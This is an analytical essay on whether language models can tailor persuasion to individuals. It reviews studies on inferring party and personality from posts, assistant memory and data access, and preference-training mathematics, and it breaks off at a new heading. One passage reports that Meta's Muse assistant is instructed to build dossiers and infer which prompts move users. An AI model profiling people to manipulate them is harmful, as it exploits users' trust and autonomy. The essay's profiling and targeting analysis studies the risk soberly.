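# Can generative models know individual users well enough to write truly personalised persuasion?

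## The question, the claim behind it and how it can be tested

Personalised persuasion uses information about a particular person to shape a message meant to change what that person believes or does. Canvassers and salespeople do it face to face. Political campaigns do a coarser version called *microtargeting*, in which they use data about small groups or individuals to choose or write different messages for them. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers and journalists have asked whether large language models, the systems that generate text for such chatbots, could tailor persuasion to each of millions of people. They have also asked whether somebody could use this ability to spread *disinformation*, which is false or misleading content intended to deceive.

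Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) were sceptical in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that language models cannot currently represent the full range of users' preferences and values and have no direct information about the users themselves, which "severely limits their ability to create truly personalized content". On preferences, they cited *Personalisation within bounds* by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), who had argued that training on pooled feedback is unlikely to represent everybody. On the limit that follows from the lack of information, they cited *What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?*, a New Yorker article by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Kirk and colleagues wrote a taxonomy of benefits and risks rather than running a persuasion experiment, and they expected individually adapted models to come soon.

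Simon, Altay and Mercier also argued that, even if models improved on both counts, the evidence suggested that microtargeting has limited effects that depend heavily on context. This claim about what microtargeting would achieve is separate from their claim about what models can do, and either could be wrong without the other. Two years later, in *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) repeated that models cannot represent the full range of preferences, but they were less firm about the missing information. They called it unclear how much current systems encode about users, and noted that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to keep a memory of them.

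### The worry that the claim answered

Before generative AI, a campaign could sort voters by age or interests, but writing a separate message for each one was far too expensive. Language models make that writing cheap. People who worry about this expect large numbers of messages that play on each reader's beliefs and weak points. An anxious voter, for instance, might get a version of an ad that dwells on danger. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) describe political microtargeting as tailoring based on "personal vulnerabilities" and regard its persuasive benefits as well established.

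Even small effects can matter. Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political messages matched to readers' personalities and found rather small effects. They then simulated 100,000 readers and estimated that a perfect match in style would persuade 2,490 more of them than a typical mismatch, enough to decide a close election. However, they counted readers as persuaded if their rating of the message crossed the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, which is a much weaker effect than changing their vote.

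El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, receives replies and can change its approach after each one. Over a long conversation, it can influence the user in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for people to review.

The usual precedent is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that combined personal data with estimates of personality and worked on Donald Trump's campaign in the 2016 US presidential election. Commentators also linked it to that year's British referendum on leaving the European Union. Its managers claimed great influence. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, recalls that critics at the time saw little more than marketing hype, and says later research largely debunked the claims.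 Simon is a party to this dispute, but there is also an independent reason for doubt. An election result cannot show how many votes a firm's messages moved, because no comparable electorate went without them. Ted Cruz and Ben Carson also used the firm in 2016, and both lost the Republican nomination. Cambridge Analytica also came before models that write fluent text on request, so its record is weak evidence about them.

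Much of the worry is about manipulation, which is narrower than persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. They call it rational when it supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise note that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

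Personalisation can serve honest persuasion or manipulation. A model given the fact that somebody rents a flat might produce the true argument about housing policy that matters most to renters, or a paragraph that plays on the fear of eviction. Researchers who record only how far opinion moved cannot tell the two apart.

### How a language model is trained and prompted

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of the text that comes next. Developers first *pre-train* it on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. They then refine it, and one common method is *preference fine-tuning*, which is further training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers often use those choices to train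 a second model, called a *reward model*, to score answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This process usually produces a single set of weights that serves every user.

When somebody uses the model, the weights stay fixed and the prompt varies. The prompt contains whatever the user types. It usually also contains a *system prompt*, hidden instructions and context that the model reads before the user's message. In symbols, the model draws its answer from a distribution

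$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Information about a person can therefore enter by two routes, and the 2023 argument is mostly about $\theta$. Pooled training does not fit the weights to any one user's tastes, and the details of most private lives are not in the training data. But an operator can put ten lines about a person into the system prompt, and then the model has direct information about that person for as long as the prompt lasts.

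Simon, Altay and Mercier mention retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. They had recent news and facts in mind, but the same method can easily fetch a *user profile*, a stored description of a person in words or numbers. So the claim that models hold no information about their users may be roughly true of the weights, but it may not hold for a finished product. Only experiments can show whether a model makes good use of a profile.

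### Four kinds of fact about a person

"Information about the person" can mean several things. Demographics are facts such as age, gender and place of residence. Personality traits are stable tendencies in how someone feels and behaves, and the most common scheme measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A value is a lasting principle, such as fairness, that a person uses to judge many things. A preference is the option a person would choose or rate higher when comparing, for example, two chatbot answers or two tax policies.

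People can share demographics and values but differ in personality and political opinions. For example, two retired nurses of 65 who live on the same street might match on demographics, but one worries a great deal and the other hardly at all. Both might care about fairness above everything, yet one wants a wealth tax and the other opposes it because they disagree about what is fair.

The word "preference" causes the most confusion because it can refer to different things. Kirk and colleagues distinguish adapting to a user's values from adapting to narrower tastes in communication, such as length or formality, and from storing facts about the user. Preference fine-tuning uses data on which answers people like, while research on political persuasion usually concerns which policies or candidates they like. A chatbot could therefore suit someone's taste for short, informal answers perfectly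 without having any information about how they vote.

So a result about one kind of information does not carry over to the others. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political attributes and found that the tailored messages did no better than the best untailored one. Teeny and Matz warned against treating this as proof that AI cannot improve personalised persuasion, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and had already suggested that the result might be a lower bound.

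### What has to go right

From here on, *personalisation* means changing what a model says based on information about the particular person it addresses. Five things must go right for it to give a propagandist any advantage, and we could observe a failure in each.

1. The sender needs information about the person. Where this fails, the records are missing, stale or wrong, and guesses about the person are no better than guesses from national averages.
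2. The information has to yield a usable profile. A model might have all the facts in its prompt and still predict the person's answer to a new question no better than it would for anybody of the same age and party.
3. The message must differ because of the profile. If one could swap the letters written for two very different people and neither would notice, or if only the greeting and the home town differ, this step has failed.
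4. The tailored message must change the person's mind more than a *generic message*, one written to persuade anyone. Failure here looks like two groups whose opinions move by the same amount.
5. The message has to reach the person, who may never see it or may scroll past. Simon, Altay and Mercier regard the cost of reaching people as the real bottleneck.

The 2023 argument about preferences and missing information concerns the profile and what the model can write from it, while the fallback argument concerns whether the message changes the reader's mind. This distinction matters when reading experiments because a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If a tailored message beats a good generic one, the profile was usable and the model used it, at least with the information supplied in that experiment. If it does not, the profile may have been poor, the text may not have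 reflected it, or tailoring may not help much even with an excellent profile. Experimenters usually collect the information themselves and pay people to take part, so their results are little guide to how hard it would be to get the data or the audience in real life.

### How to measure a change of mind

Experimenters measure persuasion by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before anyone reads anything. One group gets the persuasive message and a *control group* does not. Everyone then reports an opinion, and the *persuasive effect* is the difference between the groups' averages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. After a conversation with the March 2025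 version of GPT-4o, people's ratings were on average 11.76 points closer to the position it argued for than the control group's.

Researchers report these shifts in percentage points, but a shift of 10 points is a change in average agreement and does not mean that 10 people in 100 changed sides. The figure also depends on the range used to convert the shift into percentage points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) reports shifts of about 0.05 to 0.08 units as 2.5 to 4 percentage points. This corresponds to dividing by 2, presumably the length of the attitude scale. Dividing by the full range of possible changes, from −1.33 to 2, would have given 1.5 to 2.4 points.

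Other researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 2.5 points is 0.1 standard deviations. This lets researchers compare studies that asked different questions, though the same shift will look bigger in a sample whose members already held similar views.

None of this yet isolates personalisation. For that one needs the *personalisation gain*, the persuasive effect of the personalised message minus that of the best generic one. Writing $\bar Y$ for a group's average opinion,

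$$G = (\bar Y_{\text{personalised}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{generic}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}}) = \bar Y_{\text{personalised}} - \bar Y_{\text{generic}}$$

and the control group drops out. An experiment that compares a personalised message only with silence cannot estimate $G$ at all, because any decent argument beats silence. The generic message also has to be a strong one. If the personalised group gets a carefully argued letter and everybody else gets a bland leaflet, $G$ will mostly reflect the quality of the argument.

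The 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts shows a good way to test whether fitting a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Besides a control group and the best generic message, they included messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the *wrong* attributes. GPT-4 wrote these in the same way as the correctly tailored messages, so if the correct ones do better, the fit to the reader is the likely reason.

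The gain from personalising a message is usually much smaller than the message's overall effect, which makes it hard to detect. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions demographic and political details too. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reviewed the field and called the evidence mixed, with gains of around 3 points in some studies and small or null results in others. Other things being equal, detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many participants, so a study of a few hundred people that reports no significant gain may have had little chance of detecting one.

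What experimenters ask people afterwards also matters. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found the messages. Simon and Altay point out that such studies find much larger effects than studies that record people's opinions after the message, and that people give higher ratings to political messages they agree with. Messages fitted to the reader's tastes seem especially likely to get higher ratings for this reason. Someone who already wants lower taxes may feel that a low-tax ad speaks to them personally and rate it as very persuasive, even though it hasn't changed their opinion.

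## What a model can learn about a person from text and records

By December 2026, the leading assistants kept notes on their users and could read their email if the users allowed it, so the claim in *Misinformation reloaded?* that models have no direct information about their users was wrong about them. The claim was closer to the truth for anyone outside the companies that run these assistants, who had to work from bought records and public posts and let a model guess the rest. How accurate the guesses are depends a lot on the trait and on how unusual the person is.

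### Who can use which data

| Source | The assistant's provider | An advertiser | An outside propagandist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types in a chat | Yes | Can aim ads at topics but cannot read the chat | Only by running the chatbot or posing as someone to talk to |
| Memory of past chats | Yes | Cannot read it; reports conflict on whether it affects which ads appear | Not without a break-in, apart from what an agent's behaviour gives away |
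| Custom instructions | Yes | No known access | Not without a break-in |
| Connected accounts | Yes, those the user connects | Meta says its assistant's data does not reach its ad system | Not without a break-in |
| Bought or leaked records | Can buy them | Can buy them and upload lists of people to target | Can buy or steal them |
| Public posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2023, users already gave ChatGPT direct information about themselves when they mentioned a divorce or a sick parent, but it usually lost that information when the chat ended. Two features now preserve such information across chats. Custom instructions are notes that a user writes for the model to read in every chat, and memory automatically saves facts from past chats. Google calls Gemini's version of memory "personal context".

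Connected accounts can give an assistant information that the user never typed for it. OpenAI's dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers and then learns how the user likes to work. The user chooses which apps it can work across (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026), so one person's dot may have far more information to use than another's. Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

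Meta's Muse, a personal assistant released in September 2026, builds the most detailed profile that journalists have described. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) draws on Muse's internal instructions, which users can open. Every hour, Muse updates files on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, including people who have never used it. The files cover how the user met each contact, what they have in common and what they argue about. The instructions direct Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to work out which prompts users respond to. One example reads "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Such a note records what gets a person to act, which is probably more useful to a persuader than the person's age or political party.

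Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It says it does not send Muse's data to its advertising system, although it does collect lessons from users' assistants, with names removed, to improve the product. The instructions show only what Meta designed Muse to record, so the dossiers could still be full of mistakes.

Advertisers get much less information about users. Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI matches ads to queries its own system writes, which advertisers cannot see. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, according to tests by the news site 404 Media described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). A list has to match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and OpenAI does not reveal who matched.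 For example, an advertiser could upload contact details for 30,000 people its records describe as renters and try to show them all an ad about rents, but it could not read their chats or write a separate ad for each of them.

It is less clear whether ads draw on past chats. In *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, Teixeira (2026) reported from Brazil that they do, though OpenAI says it shares no personal data with advertisers. A few weeks later, in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, Pogorelec (2026) wrote that ads are chosen by the topic of the current conversation, without using past chats or memories. The rules may differ between countries.

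An outside propagandist ordinarily has no access to a person's memory files or connected accounts. A personal agent that deals with other people on its user's behalf can reveal some things about the user through its choices, as *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed with invented users. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) also raised the possibility in a footnote that chatbots posing as real people could form relationships on social media and then feed their new friends misinformation, though they considered this entirely speculative at the time. Otherwise the propagandist has only the person's public posts and records that anyone can buy or steal. Those records may well contain an address or a list of purchases, but they are less likely to describe the person's personality, so a model has to infer it.

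### How a model infers what nobody told it

Suppose a man never writes about politics but posts in a car forum that he is saving up for a Rivian, an American brand of electric vehicle. An operator pastes the post into a prompt and asks a model whether the writer is a Republican or a Democrat. In the model's training data, people who wrote warmly about electric trucks also tended to write other things that Democrats write. The model learned this association even though nobody labelled the text by party, so the mention of a Rivian raises the probability it gives to "Democrat". The operator can also ask it to state its confidence, say from 1 to 5.

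Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what an ideal guesser would do with the cue:

$$\frac{P(\text{Dem} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{Rep} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{Dem})}{P(\text{Rep})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{Dem})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{Rep})}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two groups are, and the second compares how often each produces the cue. If the forum has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and Democrats are four times as likely to write such a post, the odds that its author is a Democrat are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A language model's guesses may not follow this rule. Its confidence ratings are generated text too, so someone has to check whether its more confident guesses are more often correct.

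In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues that reveal a writer's politics. On Reddit, Democrats used "Rivian", "EV" and "Taylor Swift" disproportionately often. On the debating site Debate.org, supporters of the two parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, yet GPT-4o was more confident than usual about texts that contained these terms. It was presumably relying on what people said about abortion, rather than on the word itself.

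Researchers were making such inferences long before ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues list studies that used Facebook Likes, browsing histories, personal websites and music listening, including a well-known 2013 paper by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel. Researchers usually collected records from many people whose traits they already knew and trained a statistical model on them. Anyone who can write a prompt can now try to make these inferences with a language model.

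### Guessing a person's party

Lee and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and a much smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used 22,265 arguments from 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. Reddit users do not declare a party, so the researchers selected 1,992 people whose comments had earned approval in either r/Conservative or r/democrats, then collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments in other Reddit forums. Both samples were split almost equally between the parties.

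They scored the guesses by macro F1. For one party, let $P$ be the share of people the model assigns to it who are members, and $R$ the share of its members whom the model finds. Then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the average of $F_1$ over the two parties. With two equal groups, random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect guessing gives 1.

The models did only moderately well from a single text. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. GPT-4o's guesses were better when its stated confidence was higher. Its least confident guesses were no better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. Lee and colleagues therefore combined the guesses about each person and counted only the most confident. GPT-4o then scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit using only texts on subjects other than politics, and 0.750 and 0.829 using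 openly political texts.

What people on Debate.org wrote about religion revealed their party almost as well as what they wrote about politics (0.742), while what they wrote about sport, music, fashion and films revealed much less. Some of the supposedly nonpolitical Reddit forums were not very neutral. The category "Society" included MarchAgainstNazis, and "Science" included climateskeptics. In an analysis of half the users, the researchers used a trained classifier to remove texts that looked political, and GPT-4o still scored 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit.

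Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o with older methods by training ordinary classifiers on four fifths of the data and testing both on the remaining fifth. GPT-4o got no labelled examples. When each method took a simple majority vote over all of a person's texts, GPT-4o scored 0.676 on Reddit and the best trained classifier scored 0.631. On single nonpolitical texts from Debate.org, GPT-4o had no significant lead over the best classifier. Weighting GPT-4o's votes by its confidence raised its Reddit score to 0.735, but comparing that score with the classifiers' would be unfair, since several of them also produce probabilities that the researchers could have used as weights. The gain in accuracy from GPT-4o was therefore modest, and the bigger change was that a propagandist no longer needed any training data.

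These people were also easier to classify than most because they had announced their party or won approval in a partisan forum. Someone who votes Republican every four years and never discusses it probably leaves less evidence of their party. The sample included no independents or non-voters. Newer models may well do better than a 2024 one. But even a correct guess about party may not help a persuader much, since Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring when GPT-4 had people's real attributes.

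### Guessing a person's personality

Personality is harder to check, because it has no equivalent of a party label and people differ by degrees. Researchers have looked for it in text since at least 2007, when Mairesse and colleagues reported results for all big five traits in both conversation and writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) reports a harder test. A *digital twin* is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. The researchers gave models the posts of 125 Facebook users, typically about 870 words per user, and had the models fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as each user. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5 for each trait and compared it with the user's real score. The posts came from MyPersonality, a research dataset that its owners withdrew around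 the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, though a small part is still public.

The four models were GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The study is useful because Di Cursi and colleagues compared them with baselines. They ran each model again without the posts to see its default answers. They also made guesses without a model, either by drawing a random score from the distribution in a survey of more than 130,000 people or by giving everyone the average score.

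On openness, GPT-4 missed the real score by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for the random draw, but Gemma and Llama missed by only 0.47 without seeing any posts. The random draw is a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, it misses by about 1.4 times as much as always guessing the average, so a model can beat it without any information about individuals.

The researchers then split the users by their real scores. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Half the sample scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will look accurate on average. But it will be badly wrong about people who are not, and a personalised message for them would have to differ most from a generic one.

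The posts did help in some cases. They cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered all the questions at once. However, Gemma's error was only 0.57 in the same set-up without posts. Much of Llama's improvement may therefore have come from moving away from odd default answers rather than from learning about the person. GPT-4 did best overall. Its most convincing result was also on agreeableness, where the posts helped with low scorers too, but this did not hold across the other traits.

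Giving the models more text did not reliably improve their accuracy. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of text from the six longest collections of posts, and its error sometimes fell, sometimes stayed flat and sometimes rose. The smaller models' errors varied more, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond roughly 3,500 words.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models each person's real trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 could then answer convincingly as people with high, middling and low extraversion or neuroticism, but did less well on the other traits. The smaller models still drifted towards average answers for at least some of the unusual people. Working out what a person is like and using that knowledge consistently are therefore separate difficulties for a model.

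I would not read this as a limit on the models of December 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three are small. Each outer quarter contained only about 31 people, and a few hundred words of Facebook posts give a model much less to go on than an inbox, or the long surveys and interviews that other researchers have used to build digital twins. Anyone who reports that a newer model can tell someone's personality from their posts should make the same comparisons, to show that the model does better with the posts than without them and that this holds for unusual people.

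### Why rare traits are hard to find

Even a classifier that does well on a balanced sample can fail when the trait is rare. Imagine that a propagandist wants to find voters who would abandon their party over one particular issue, and that 200 people in a group of 10,000 would do so. A model reads everybody's posts and is right about 80% of the people who have the trait and 80% of those who do not. It correctly flags 160 of the 200. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 9,800, which is 1,960 people. The chance that a flagged person has the trait is therefore

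$$\frac{160}{160 + 1960} \approx 7.5\%$$

In a group where half the people had the trait, the same model's flags would be right 80% of the time. In a group of 10,000 where only 2% had it, even a model that was right about 95% of the people with the trait and 95% of those without it would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, with 190 correct flags and 490 false ones. A model that never flagged anyone in that group would be 98% accurate but useless.

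A propagandist who only needs a better mailing list might be satisfied with 7.5%, because it is almost four times the 2% in the whole group and an extra message costs very little. But one who wants to tailor each message to who the reader really is would get about 12 out of every 13 readers wrong.

More evidence can fix this in principle. Each flag from the 80% model multiplies the odds by 4, so three independent flags would raise the chance from 2% to about 57%. But one person's posts are rarely independent. A man who writes about his Rivian probably also writes about charging stations, so the second post adds little evidence. An assistant's provider can often avoid the problem, because the user may have told the assistant about the trait or mentioned it in an email the assistant can read.

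## How a language model is adapted to one person's preferences

An assistant's provider can record not only what users write but also which answers they like, for instance by asking them to choose between two. The provider could learn from that record how to suit each user, but ordinary training pools everyone's choices. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues doubted in 2023 that such training could represent everyone.

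Kirk and colleagues objected partly to who does the choosing, a problem they called the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Developers typically relied on fewer than 100 paid raters, mainly in the US. In one dataset five contractors supplied half the judgements, and in another about 20 people supplied 80%. A developer could fix this by recruiting more people from more places. The problem with pooling judgements is harder to fix, because it would remain even if every user in the world contributed.

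### What pooling does to a disagreement

Developers usually turn people's choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that somebody prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ after the prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training picks the scores that best fit the recorded choices, but the formula has no variable for the person choosing.

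Suppose that 60% of users like direct answers and choose them over hedged ones in 90% of comparisons. The other 40% choose the hedged answer in 90% of comparisons. If everybody votes equally often, the direct answer wins

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

of the time. The score gap that fits a 58 to 42 split is $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$. Fitted separately, the gap would be 2.2 in favour of direct answers for one group and 2.2 against them for the other. The pooled score therefore describes a mild liking for directness that nobody in the data has.

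The next step of training can turn this mild liking into a strong habit. Developers adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the best trade-off is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gave direct and hedged answers equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives direct answers 58% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives them 96% of the time, and the users who like hedged answers get one in about 4% of replies.

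A model that always answers directly serves the 60% who prefer direct answers as well as any personalised model could. Only the other 40% would benefit from personalisation, because they would get a style they choose in 90% of comparisons instead of one they choose in 10%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. When one group is larger, the pooled estimate is always further from the smaller group's preference than from the larger group's (0.48 against 0.32 in the example), and the distance from the smaller group's preference grows as the larger group grows. They describe pooled training as majority voting. Strictly, the reward model reproduces the share of votes, and the majority's preference almost completely prevails only when developers then train the language model hard to maximise the reward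 model's scores.

With more than two kinds of answer, pooled scores can rank the majority's favourite below another answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given enough data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, the pooled scores rank answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. Suppose a model can give a direct answer, a hedged answer or a list of links. 60% of users rank direct answers first, hedged ones second and links last, while the other 40% rank hedged answers first, links second and direct ones last. If everyone votes consistently, direct answers beat each alternative in 60% of votes. Hedged answers win 40% of votes against direct ones and 100% against links, an average of 70%, so they rank first.

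A comparison also records which answer a rater preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users then have a few lines less to read, but poorer students lose advice they depend on. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that raters who understand how their choices are combined could misreport their preferences to steer the result.

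So the mathematics supports the 2023 argument, but only for differences between people that the prompt leaves out. The scores depend on the prompt $x$, which can contain "I'm a nurse, be blunt" or a page about the user. All personalisation methods add the missing information about the user to the formula in some way.

### Profiles, summaries and retrieved memories

The easiest way to adapt a model to one person is to write a profile of them into the system prompt, which needs no further training. The profile may contain demographics, or instructions that users write themselves. The weakness of this method is that people may not know or say what they like. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and a match with their own values. They then had the same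 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The qualities people had said they cared about were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer, though the researchers suspect that the task's design contributed to this.

To summarise a user's past behaviour, another language model reads their old conversations and choices and writes a short description, such as "likes concrete steps and dislikes being lectured", which goes into the system prompt. Retrieval instead puts past exchanges similar to the current one into the prompt, such as one in which the user chose the shorter answer.

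*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on the PRISM data. Given some of a person's past choices, each method had to predict which of two answers that person preferred in a new conversation. The judges were two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Without information about the user, they were right about 56% of the time. Adding five retrieved examples left accuracy at 56%, and written summaries mostly raised it to 57% or 58%. The paper's own method, which compresses a person's choices into learned numbers and combines them with the current conversation, reached 59%. The margins of error were a little over one point, so most of the differences between methods are hard to tell from chance.

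People do not always choose the same way twice, so perfect prediction is impossible. Even so, the judges mostly predicted which answers people in general prefer, and knowing the individual added at most three points.

### Learning a vector for each user

The remaining method changes the training. It starts from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues devised as a way to train on people's choices without a separate reward model. They took the equation for the best trade-off above and solved it for the score:

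$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left of each score is

$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Developers can then fit the language model to the choices directly by minimising

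$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded choices, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. $\beta$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as before. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

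Li and colleagues' version, P-DPO, adds the user $u$. The probability of an answer now depends on who is asking, and so does its score, $s_\theta(y,u)$. The gap between the winning and the losing answer becomes

$$\Delta(u) = s_\theta(y_w,u) - s_\theta(y_l,u), \qquad s_\theta(y,u) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This measures how strongly the model, when it answers user $u$, favours the answer that $u$ chose. Training minimises

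$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_p}\Big[\alpha \log\sigma\big(\Delta(u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\Delta(u_0)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_p$ is a set of choices that also records who made each one, and $u_0$ is a generic user who stands for everybody. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the effort between suiting the individual and suiting the generic user.

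The model represents each user as a small block of numbers, $e_u$, placed in front of the prompt. The block takes up the positions of a few words but doesn't correspond to any real words, and training adjusts it together with the model's weights. To reduce the data needed, the method can build each block as a mixture, $e_u = V w_u$. All users share the components in $V$, and only the mixing weights $w_u$ are specific to one person. In the example with direct and hedged answers, two components would be enough. A user with no recorded choices gets the generic block.

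Li and colleagues tested whether the method could separate people who disagree, using data from ten workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the data so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one, then trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote longer summaries for the seven but nothing for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. An empty summary satisfies the training objective, because the shortest possible text wins every comparison, but it is useless to someone who wants a short summary. The method learns to produce text that wins comparisons, which can differ from what the person wants.

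Another experiment used real preferences from the PRISM data for training. The P-DPO models beat a model trained with ordinary DPO and given a description of the user, with win rates of 62% to 66%. But GPT-4o judged the responses by playing the part of 20 of the users, and the comparison covered only 76 exchanges.

### PRISM-X: asking the people themselves

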